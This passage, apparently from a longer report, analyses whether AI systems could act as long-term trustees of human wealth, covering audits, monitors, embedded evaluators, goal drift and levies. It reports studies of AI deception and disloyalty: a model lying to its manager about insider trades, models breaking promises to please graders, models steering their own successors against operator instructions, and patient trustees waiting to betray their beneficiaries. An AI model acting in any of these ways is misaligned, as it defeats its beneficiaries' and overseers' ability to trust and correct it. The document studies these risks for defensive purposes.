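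Beneficiaries might not feel robbed by a trustee that diverted 1 percent of their fund each year, because they would still become much richer. At a 6 percent return with nothing paid out, the fund would grow to 124 times its original size in a century. Under an honest trustee it would grow to 339 times, so the diversion would take nearly two thirds of their claim on the economy.

They also couldn't spot the diversion in the returns. If they compare the fund with a market index, the gap between the two might typically swing by σ percentage points a year even when nothing is being diverted. To be reasonably sure that an average shortfall of d points isn't bad luck, they need about (2σ/d)² years of data. With swings of 10 points and a shortfall of 1 point, that is 400 years, by which time 2 percent of the money is left. With swings of 2 points, it is 16 years. A fund that stays close to an index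 is much easier to check, but it can't invest in the new kinds of capital that the index misses. If a fund does invest in them, checkers have to trace where its money goes.

### Why a good record is weak evidence

People usually trust a manager who has behaved well for a long time. That makes sense when dishonest managers are impatient, because most of them will have given themselves away by then. A long record of good behavior is weaker evidence that an AI trustee is honest, because beneficiaries choose it partly for its patience, and a patient trustee that is dishonest can wait longer before it cheats them.

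Suppose a disloyal trustee could take everything it manages, and values each extra dollar equally. It gains by waiting if

g > ρ + k

where g is the growth rate of the money it controls, ρ is its discount rate and k is the yearly chance that someone replaces it first. With growth of 9 percent and a 2 percent chance of replacement, a manager who discounts the future at 20 percent a year would steal now. One that discounts it at 0.5 percent would wait, and in the meantime it would have every reason to manage the fund well, since it expects to own the fund one day.

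Suppose beneficiaries initially see a 10 percent chance that their trustee is disloyal. If a disloyal trustee had a 20 percent chance of revealing itself each year, 20 years without any sign of disloyalty would reduce their estimate to about 0.1 percent. If the yearly chance were 1 percent, the estimate would fall only to 8 percent. If a disloyal trustee would do nothing wrong for the first 50 years, the estimate would still be 10 percent after 20.

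The same problem affects the hazard of loss. As calculated earlier, this hazard can be at most 1.3 percent a year if delegation is to match direct holding on expected share. To be 95 percent confident that it is below that limit, people would need about 230 years of trusteeship without a failure. Ten independent trustees could provide that much evidence in 23 years, but ten copies of one system would provide much less. The calculation also assumes that the hazard is constant, which would be false for a trustee that behaved well while waiting for a good opportunity to betray its beneficiaries.

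Human fraud can last a long time too. For decades, Bernard Madoff sent his clients statements showing steady gains. When the scheme collapsed in 2008, their accounts listed about $65 billion that did not exist.

A good record shows that a trustee is competent and rules out those that would steal early, but it is little evidence of what a trustee will do once nobody can take the money back.

### What happened when AI agents ran businesses

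So far, researchers have mostly tested whether AI agents can run a business at all. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charged them $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than twice what a human volunteer made, but its worst run ended below $500. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, wrote to executives who did not exist and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of the account, it sent emergency emails about unauthorised charges.

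Anthropic ran a real-world test in 2025, when a Claude model managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. The model passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff, who were nearly all of its customers. Schäfer recalls in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the model also became confused about its own identity. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters later talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. These agents were too obliging to whoever was asking, though they had not turned against their owners. The same fault would be serious in a trustee that has to refuse requests for larger payouts.

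Later simulations are harder. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and a companion version has several agents compete. Andon Labs, which built both, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sent rivals to scammers when they asked it for good suppliers. This deception might have pleased its owner, but it isn't reassuring about how truthful the system's own reports would be.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had each model run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Each model started with 40,000 yuan, chose among 1,372 products, waited about three days for deliveries and paid 35 yuan for each visit to a machine. The study based demand on sales records from a real vending company and compared the models with a simple program that followed fixed rules for ordering and pricing.

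| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Assets gained per dollar of AI running costs (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules. Several of the others were cheap models and not their developers' best, so the ranking matters less than how hard it would be for an owner to judge the managers. GPT-6.1 Sol set by far the worst prices, missing about 30 yuan of profit per machine per day, or roughly 109,000 yuan over the whole run. An owner couldn't have learned this from the final total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly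 near the end than near the beginning. The comparison with fixed rules is worth borrowing, because a trustee that can't beat a simple program after costs isn't worth the risk of appointing.

AI agents have done worse with real businesses. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, according to *World's first AI store manager*. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. By September the shop was losing money. An AI trustee could forget its mandate as Luna forgot its policy, so it is not enough for the mandate to exist only in the trustee's memory.

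The company's café in Stockholm shows that an early record can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. In May, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that running the AI often cost at least as much as the day's revenue.

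Andon Labs then gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account and no human help. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few human founders make a profit in three days, so the losses prove little. But the ranking shows a risk of judging AI trustees over short contracts, because the agent that barely tried came first, and an agent that left its money in the bank would have beaten it.

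There is less evidence on AI as a financial agent with a duty to someone else. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, GPT-4 worked as a trader at a simulated firm under pressure to improve its results. It often traded on an illegal inside tip and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but this is the classic agency problem, because the manager could see the profit and had to rely on the agent's account of how it was made.

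### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores what a model does and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

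Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for the task.

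The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, had a similar result. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tests also increased its average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

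If beneficiaries select and retrain AI trustees based on the results in their annual reports, they may get a trustee that aims to report good results rather than achieve them. Such a trustee would serve them well as long as its reports were accurate. Accuracy is easiest to guarantee for listed shares, which have a public price, and hardest for private companies whose value the trustee has to estimate. Those companies might also be the investments that earn the most in a fast-changing economy.

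The finding comes from one training run of one family of models, on fairly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to refine the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a model that passes may not have absorbed the beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted them. Even so, the method could provide evidence that a clean record can't. Within weeks, beneficiaries could give copies of a candidate opposite beliefs about what its auditors reward, and see whether it kept serving the beneficiaries in both cases.

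### Ways of checking a trustee

#### Loyalty and accounts

Trust law deals with hidden action by forbidding a trustee to make deals with itself unless the beneficiaries, the court or the trust's terms allow it. Courts therefore generally don't have to judge whether such a deal was fair. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have got the lease otherwise. Trustees must also keep accounts and show them to beneficiaries, and it is up to the trustee to justify each payment.

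A strict rule of this kind suits beneficiaries who know less than their trustee, because they have to prove only that the trustee had an interest. But it isn't obvious what counts as an interest for an AI trustee. The system might own nothing and still favour companies run by copies of itself or by its developer. A mandate could forbid such dealings outright, but the trustee would then miss some good investments.

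#### Independent auditors

An auditor can check that the assets exist and that money went to the recipients recorded in the accounts. This works best if one firm holds the assets and another decides what to buy, so that a trustee can't invent a balance. Auditors can check a sample of payments rather than all of them. If a trustee has made 500 improper payments, a random check of 1 percent of all payments has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the auditor still has to recognise that payment as improper, and it is hard to tell a badly chosen investment from an unlucky one.

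Auditors also answer to whoever hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI trustee should likewise have no say in who audits it or how much the auditor is paid.

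#### Rival AI reviewers

A human auditor may not be able to follow a superhuman investor's decisions, but another AI system might. It could examine every transaction at once, and a system from a different developer is less likely to share the trustee's loyalties. Using several reviewers could help further. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of improper transactions, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 percent get past all three. But if a tenth of improper transactions would fool any system trained on similar data, adding more such reviewers never brings the share missed below 10 percent.

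Reviewers can also check the trustee's internal activity with a monitor like the one Højmark and colleagues describe. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, that monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Such signs are a reason to investigate but don't prove disloyalty.

A reviewer capable enough to judge the trustee is also capable of being disloyal, and it may have learned to please whoever grades its reviews. If people reward it for finding fraud, it may report fraud that isn't there. Reviewers are safest to use where humans can check their findings, for example by tracing a suspicious payment the reviewer flagged.

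#### Staged transfers

Beneficiaries can hand over a little at first and more as the trustee proves itself. This limits the losses an incompetent or impatient trustee can cause. It may backfire with a patient trustee, because the promise of a larger transfer raises g, and the trustee gains by waiting as long as g exceeds ρ + k.

The same condition suggests a better design. If each trustee's holdings are capped and any excess goes to other trustees, a disloyal trustee gains nothing by waiting after it reaches the cap. The fund would need more trustees as it grew, however, and the cap would be useless if they all worked together. Replacing trustees at random also discourages waiting, because it raises k, the trustee's effective discount rate. With a 10 percent yearly chance of replacement, a trustee that discounts the future at 0.5 percent a year would wait only while its holdings grew faster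 than 10.5 percent a year. The replacement has to be a different system, since a disloyal trustee loses nothing if its successor has the same goals.

#### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most of these checks begin after the trustee has started work. A hidden loyalty to the developer would probably arise during training, when beneficiaries have no access to the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers and can't show how well a company supervises its own systems. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

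In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

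METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but the public is still a principal relying on an agent.

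OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say this falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. NPR reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

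*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists more of the terms. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

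These programmes are a few weeks or months old, and they examine how companies build and supervise models, not how any model looks after somebody's money. They also exist because the companies agreed to them, whereas a trust's beneficiaries can go to court and demand the accounts whether or not the trustee agrees. People who depended on an AI trustee would need a similar right to have someone inspect how its developer trained it.

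## Keeping the trustee's purpose from drifting

A trustee could pass a yearly audit of whether it followed its mandate and still, over centuries, end up serving a purpose its founders would have rejected, if that purpose changed slowly enough. This value drift can happen in four ways. The trustee can gradually reinterpret its mandate. A newer model can replace the trustee and interpret the mandate differently. Wealth can move to the trustees that do the least for people, even if no trustee changes. The beneficiaries can also come to want something else, perhaps because the trustee persuaded them.

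### Trustees that reinterpret their mandate

The trustee must interpret a mandate to "support human flourishing" every time it makes a decision. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a supervisor struggles to catch drift as it happens because it builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI agents that managed a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The agent bought and sold shares each simulated quarter, while news stories and stakeholder emails pressured it to pursue the other goal but never contained an order to switch. The drift score is the drop in the fraction of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, so a fall from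 80 percent without pressure to 60 percent with it gives a score of 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when instructed simply to maximise profits. They drifted much less when also instructed to ignore emissions completely.

Another experiment is closer to a patient trustee's job. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make money for up to 64 quarters and then switch, much as a trustee might reinvest for a century before paying out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In general, the models were worse at selling the profitable shares they already held than at choosing new ones. A trustee with this fault might agree that it was time to pay people but still leave the money invested.

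Drift seems to come more from the habit of pursuing the old goal than from the length of the record. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared.

Those four models are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, under similar pressure. They gave the models firm instructions and found essentially no drift over 30 quarters.

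Newer models can still drift when their instructions conflict with what training taught them to value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. Under one rule, the agent had to skip a security check to save time, but the code contained comments in favour of keeping the check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. Similarly, a developer that trained its models to be cautious could produce a trustee that slowly abandons a mandate to take risks.

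A trustee can also forget a rule, as Luna, the AI shop manager, forgot its attendance policy. Agents that work for a long time periodically summarise their own history to save space, and a summary can leave out a rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models, and none broke a rule while the rule was in its context. After one summary, they broke the rules 30 percent of the time. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models also learn in training. A payout cap is much more like a spending limit than a safety norm. Simply copying the rule back in after each summary returned violations to zero.

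#### Trustees that rewrite their own instructions

A trustee could drift further if it were allowed to edit its mandate. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions in 54 runs of one to 101 rounds. No model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value, and honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model. But in 22 runs, the instructions lost at least one of four core themes (honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty). In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the task of making itself happier and cut its instructions from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." These may be good values, but nobody could enforce a trust deed containing only those words.

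The study measures the text of the instructions, which can be a poor guide to what a model does. GPT-4o kept rewording its instructions for 101 rounds, but for each of 20 sampled changes, a blind judge could not reliably tell the answers before the change from those after it.

A trustee may also be more likely to drift if it has more opportunity to reflect. In a pilot in *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents each had a fixed original profile and a current one they could edit. Five changed their current profile when reflection was easiest to trigger, and one did when it was hardest. This is weak evidence because the pilot used one model and one run per setting, but keeping an original that the trustee can't edit is a sensible precaution anyway.

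#### From a simulated fund to three centuries

The 64 quarters represent 16 years, but the whole record was only about 90,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that runs of the Vending-Bench simulation exceeded 20 million tokens and that every model broke down in some runs. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model's memory filling up, so more memory might not prevent them.

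Even a perfect score in these tests is weak evidence of how a trustee would behave over centuries. After the switch of goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, each of which tested it for ten quarters. That record is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1.2 percent per run. Three hundred years contain 120 such periods, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure would be 78 percent. The agents also got their goals from a prompt, and nobody retrained them along the way. The experiments are useful for finding out how trustees might drift, but not for estimating how often it would happen over centuries.

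### When a newer model takes over

People wouldn't leave a fortune with the same AI model for 300 years, because better investors would soon overtake it. If they replaced their trustee every two years, there would be 150 handovers. If each handover had a 99 percent chance of preserving the trustee's purpose, there would be a 22 percent chance of it surviving them all. Raising that to 90 percent would require each handover to have a 99.93 percent chance of success.

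A sound trustee can pick up bad habits from its predecessor's records. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a simulated fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from its goal for 30 quarters. Several models that had resisted the same pressure on their own continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. A new trustee that inherited a century of decisions might likewise treat its predecessor's mistakes as precedents. It would be safer to have the new trustee decide what it would do from the mandate alone before it sees the records.

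The outgoing trustee may also try to shape its successor. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models influence over how developers would build the next model. Without special training, they left the decision to the operator 96 percent of the time. Other models were trained to hold particular views of what they are. When the successor could carry on what one of these models identified with, the model made the successor its own continuation about half the time, against the operator's instructions. Because even ordinary self-conceptions led to this behavior, an outgoing trustee should have no part in choosing or training its replacement.

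People could instead choose successors by testing them, but each successor might score higher than the last while being less capable overall. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that this can happen when the test has a time limit. Suppose a trustee can solve ten problems, but only two of them before time runs out. Its successor solves three in time but only nine in all, the next solves four in time and eight in all, and so on. After four upgrades, the score has risen from two to six while true ability has fallen from ten to six, even though no trustee has cheated. In the same way, a trust that tested its investors on one-year forecasts could select for better short-term investing and lose the judgement needed for 50-year decisions.

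Giving the candidates more time would reveal the decline. Comparing each candidate with the original mandate, and not only with the model it replaces, would also help, because 150 changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a completely different purpose. The tests need protection too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that an evaluator can miss more problems over time if its developers keep revising it with outputs it has already approved.

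### Selection among trustees

Purposes can drift even if every trustee stays the same. If two funds start at the same size and earn the same return, but one pays people 1 percent of its wealth each year and the other pays nothing, the second fund will be e^(0.01t) times as large as the first after t years.

| Years | Share held by the fund that pays 1% | Share held by the fund that pays nothing | Yearly payout as a fraction of both funds |
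|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 27% | 73% | 0.27% |
| 200 | 12% | 88% | 0.12% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% | 0.05% |

The payouts still grow as long as the return is above 1 percent, so living standards needn't fall. But nearly all the money ends up with trustees that pay nothing to living people, even if such trustees are rare at first. If one of 100 equal funds pays nothing, it holds 17 percent of the total after 300 years and 80 percent after 600.

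A fund that pays out nothing for now is the best at preserving the human share, provided it eventually serves people. But a fund whose trustee will never pay humanity anything compounds just as fast as one whose trustee is saving for humanity.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a more general version of this problem. Aligned AI systems use some of their resources to serve people, while self-directed ones use all of theirs to make more copies of themselves. Alignment survives only if it brings some advantage, such as people restoring aligned systems after a setback.

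For trustees, the advantage could be money. In the example with two funds, people could keep them equal by moving 0.5 percent of the non-paying fund to the other one each year. This is easy if the only difference is a payout that everyone can see, but it's harder to tell which trustee is more honest or more careful. Suppose people pick the better trustee with probability q and move a fraction x of the other's money to it. To offset a cost of 1 percent a year, they need

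x = 0.5% / (2q − 1)

They must move 1 percent a year if they are right 75 percent of the time, and 2.5 percent if they are right 60 percent of the time. If they are only guessing, no amount is enough. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* likewise finds a minimum accuracy below which selection favours no alignment at all.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) shows selection acting on language models. Twenty agents sold answers to arithmetic problems. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a slightly altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The population developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The agents had no opportunity to scheme, so competition and copying were enough to produce these traits.

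*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that AI systems won't evolve a desire to dominate, as animals can, because people select them for being useful and compliant. The danger is that they flatter their users instead. This fairly describes a chatbot that needs customers, and it would also apply to a trustee that depended on new deposits, which it might attract with generous payouts and cheerful reports. But a trustee that grows by reinvesting its returns doesn't need to please anyone, and over long periods most of its wealth would come from those returns.

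The simplest protection is to bind all trustees to the same payout rule, so that none can grow faster by paying out less. Trustees could still gain an advantage in other ways, such as by spending less on explaining their decisions or by accepting profitable but dishonest deals. People could remove that advantage too by periodically redividing the money equally among the trustees, although this would also take money from those that were better investors.

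### Beneficiaries who change their minds

A trustee's purpose can drift even if it always obeys its beneficiaries, because what they want can change. Christiano warned that a rival can defeat an AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" by changing what Paul wants. A rival could also kill or frighten Paul, whereas an AI owner can protect its goal by keeping copies of it. Paul's trustee could protect him from persuasion by screening what he hears, but that would give the trustee as much power over him as the rival has.

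Kulveit describes a version of this worry that arises even without a rival. He compares people who live among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences of her own, but her parents can usually change them just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She will probably also adopt their religion and their feelings about their country. The law lets adults influence what a child likes to eat but forbids some other kinds of influence. Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar protection from AI, and accepts that this would be paternalism.

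The comparison allows that some changes of mind under AI influence are legitimate, since most people grow up to endorse much of what their parents taught them. But they can judge their parents' teaching because they eventually become as capable as their parents. People might never catch up with their AI advisers, so they would need some other way to tell good advice from manipulation.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests ways to detect drift in an AI system, and these would work for people too. One is to check whether the system's conclusion depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments. Another is to give an earlier version of the system an honest summary of the new view and ask whether that view breaks a rule the earlier version treated as unbreakable.

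Suppose beneficiaries begin to favour a much lower payout. Before acting on this, the trust could randomly assign a few thousand undecided people to get advice from the trustee, get advice from another developer's model with no stake in the fund, or discuss the question among themselves. If 70 percent of those advised by the trustee came to favour the cut, compared with 40 percent in each of the other groups, the trustee's influence would probably explain the difference. If support rose equally in all three groups, the trust would have a much stronger case that beneficiaries endorse the cut, although two models trained on similar text could share a bias.

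However, earlier selves shouldn't have an absolute veto. Many slaveholders would have been horrified by their grandchildren's views on slavery, and the grandchildren were right. Christiano is fairly tolerant of values drifting from one human generation to the next. This seems the right attitude for a trust meant to serve humanity and not just its founders, because later generations are beneficiaries too. But this tolerance is easiest to defend when people have changed one another's minds. If an AI trustee brought up the grandchildren, their new views might reflect the trustee's influence more than their own judgment.

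### How AI could hold a purpose steady

Although AI may be a new source of drift, it could also make purposes more stable than they have ever been. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and their written rules leave gaps that dead founders can't fill. Forethought argues that with artificial general intelligence, an institution could store a whole mind that understands its goals and consult it about new cases. The mind wouldn't age, and the institution could keep exact copies in many places so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

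Error correction would protect the copies themselves. If a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong in each copy, a majority vote among three independent copies would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001 percent. Mistakes would not accumulate if the institution regularly repaired damaged copies.

Using the stored mind without changing it is harder. An institution could start a fresh copy for each difficult case, so that nothing the copy learned would affect the next one. It could also describe the case differently to several copies and have them debate the answer, or have copies with little experience supervise systems that had learned much more. Forethought concludes that an institution that dominated the world could probably pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought claims that this is feasible, not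 that it is likely, and assumes that people can align AI systems.

Error correction preserves a file, but it can't guarantee that a system will keep interpreting the file the same way once it learns more about the world. Forethought acknowledges this and intends the fresh copies to deal with it. A bigger problem for a trustee is competition. A dominant institution can use slow and expensive checks because it can suppress its rivals, and it could even halt technological progress to avoid new cases that might confuse it. A trustee that competes with AI owners can do neither. It also has to keep learning, because an exact copy of today's best investor would be a bad investor in a century.

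### A purpose fixed too early

A perfectly stable mandate would also preserve its founders' mistakes. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to a school for "poor, white, male orphans". Error correction would have preserved the word "white", but after more than a decade of lawsuits the school admitted its first Black students in 1968. It began admitting girls in the 1980s.

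People who write a mandate for humanity's wealth now would have to define its beneficiaries before knowing whether to include, say, computer emulations of human brains. They might also be wrong in ways they can't yet imagine. Forethought points out that an institution could keep even an incoherent set of values stable by preventing anyone from doing the philosophy that would reveal the incoherence.

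It also suggests a compromise in which an institution resists all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A mandate would then have to specify who may change it and how.

### Ways to change a mandate

#### Expiry dates

A trust could end every 50 years unless the living beneficiaries voted to renew it. This guarantees each generation a real choice, but also gives it a chance to spend the capital. If the beneficiaries took a tenth of the fund at every renewal, that would be equivalent to spending about 0.2 percent a year, which is a small cost. If they took half, it would be 1.4 percent. A fixed expiry date also gives a manipulative trustee decades to sway the beneficiaries before they vote.

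#### Supermajorities

A mandate could instead combine a long delay with a supermajority, for example by letting beneficiaries amend it if two thirds of them agreed in two votes ten years apart. But slightly more than a third of voters could then keep a bad rule in place forever, so a clause like Girard's could survive long after most people had rejected it. The threshold could depend on how hard a change would be to undo. Raising the payout should need more votes than lowering it, because beneficiaries can later reverse a cut but can't recover capital they have spent.

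The trustee must also act on the amendment. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote their standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. After an amendment, it would therefore be safer to replace the trustee with a fresh copy that has no history of following the old rule.

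#### Courts and cy-près

Courts can change the purpose of a charitable trust under a doctrine called cy-près. Traditionally, a court may do this only if the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and it must choose a new purpose close to the old one. Francis Jackson, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery in the United States. After abolition, a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating formerly enslaved people in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867).

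Cy-près helps less when a purpose is merely out of date. In 1986 a court kept Beryl Buck's fortune in the one wealthy California county she had named because spending it there was still practicable, even if it could have done more good elsewhere. The doctrine also can't do much about gradual drift, since somebody has to notice the problem and bring a case. Its great advantage is that the judge has no stake in the fund and must give public reasons. To keep that advantage, a court would need its own AI experts. Otherwise it might have to rely on the trustee to explain what had become impracticable.

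#### Separate bodies for investing and interpreting

Investing and interpreting the trust's purpose need different kinds of AI system. An investor must keep learning and be replaced regularly to stay competitive, and either can make the purpose drift. An interpreter decides only what the mandate means, for example whether a new group of people counts as beneficiaries. It can be slow, old and cautious without lowering the fund's returns, so the trust can use exact copies of it and reset them often. A trust could have several interpreters from different developers and a human panel with the final say. The investor would carry out their rulings and have no vote.

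The weak point is the information that passes between the investor and the interpreter. An interpreter just started from a stored copy knows nothing about the present, and the investor would be the obvious source. Chen found that GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7 percent of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53 percent of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's, which more often left the rules out. The interpreters should therefore have their own copy of the mandate and learn what has changed from a source other than the investor.

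## Using taxes, limits and law to hold the share

People who can't match AI owners' saving could still hold their share through laws that tax those owners, force them to spend more, or bar AI systems from controlling wealth for their own goals.

### A levy that holds the share

Suppose a government takes a fraction τ of the AI owners' wealth each year and gives it to humans, who add it to their capital. The AI owners' wealth A then grows by (r − c_A − τ)A a year, and human wealth H grows by (r − c_H)H + τA. It follows that the human share s changes each year by

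(1 − s) × (τ − Δs)

where Δ is the spending gap. The share stops changing when

s = τ/Δ

With the earlier gap of 3.5 points, a levy of 1.75 percent holds the human share at 50 percent, and a levy of 3.15 percent holds it at 90 percent. A levy of 3.5 percent or more pushes the AI owners' share towards zero.

The human share moves toward τ/Δ over time. If humans hold more than τ/Δ, the second bracket is negative and their share falls. If they hold less, their share rises, because the levy on a large AI fortune is big compared with what humans own. Under a 1.75 percent levy, a human share that starts at 90 percent falls to 71 percent after a century and 55 percent after two centuries. A share that starts at 10 percent rises to 46 percent after a century.

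Holding a large share is cheap if people start early. When AI owners have only a tenth of all wealth, a 3.15 percent annual levy on their wealth transfers about 0.3 percent of the world's wealth each year.

#### What recipients do with the money

The formula assumes that people treat the payment as new capital and spend only their usual 4 percent of it each year. If they spend all of it as it arrives, the levy slows the AI owners but adds nothing to human capital. A 1.75 percent levy then makes the odds halve every 40 years instead of every 20, and the human share still goes to zero. If people reinvest a fraction k of the payment, the share settles at

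s = kτ / (Δ − τ + kτ)

which is a third if they reinvest half and 9 percent if they reinvest a tenth. A government that wants to hold the share should therefore pay the levy in shares that people can't sell, or into a public fund, and not in cash.

#### What the levy assumes about enforcement

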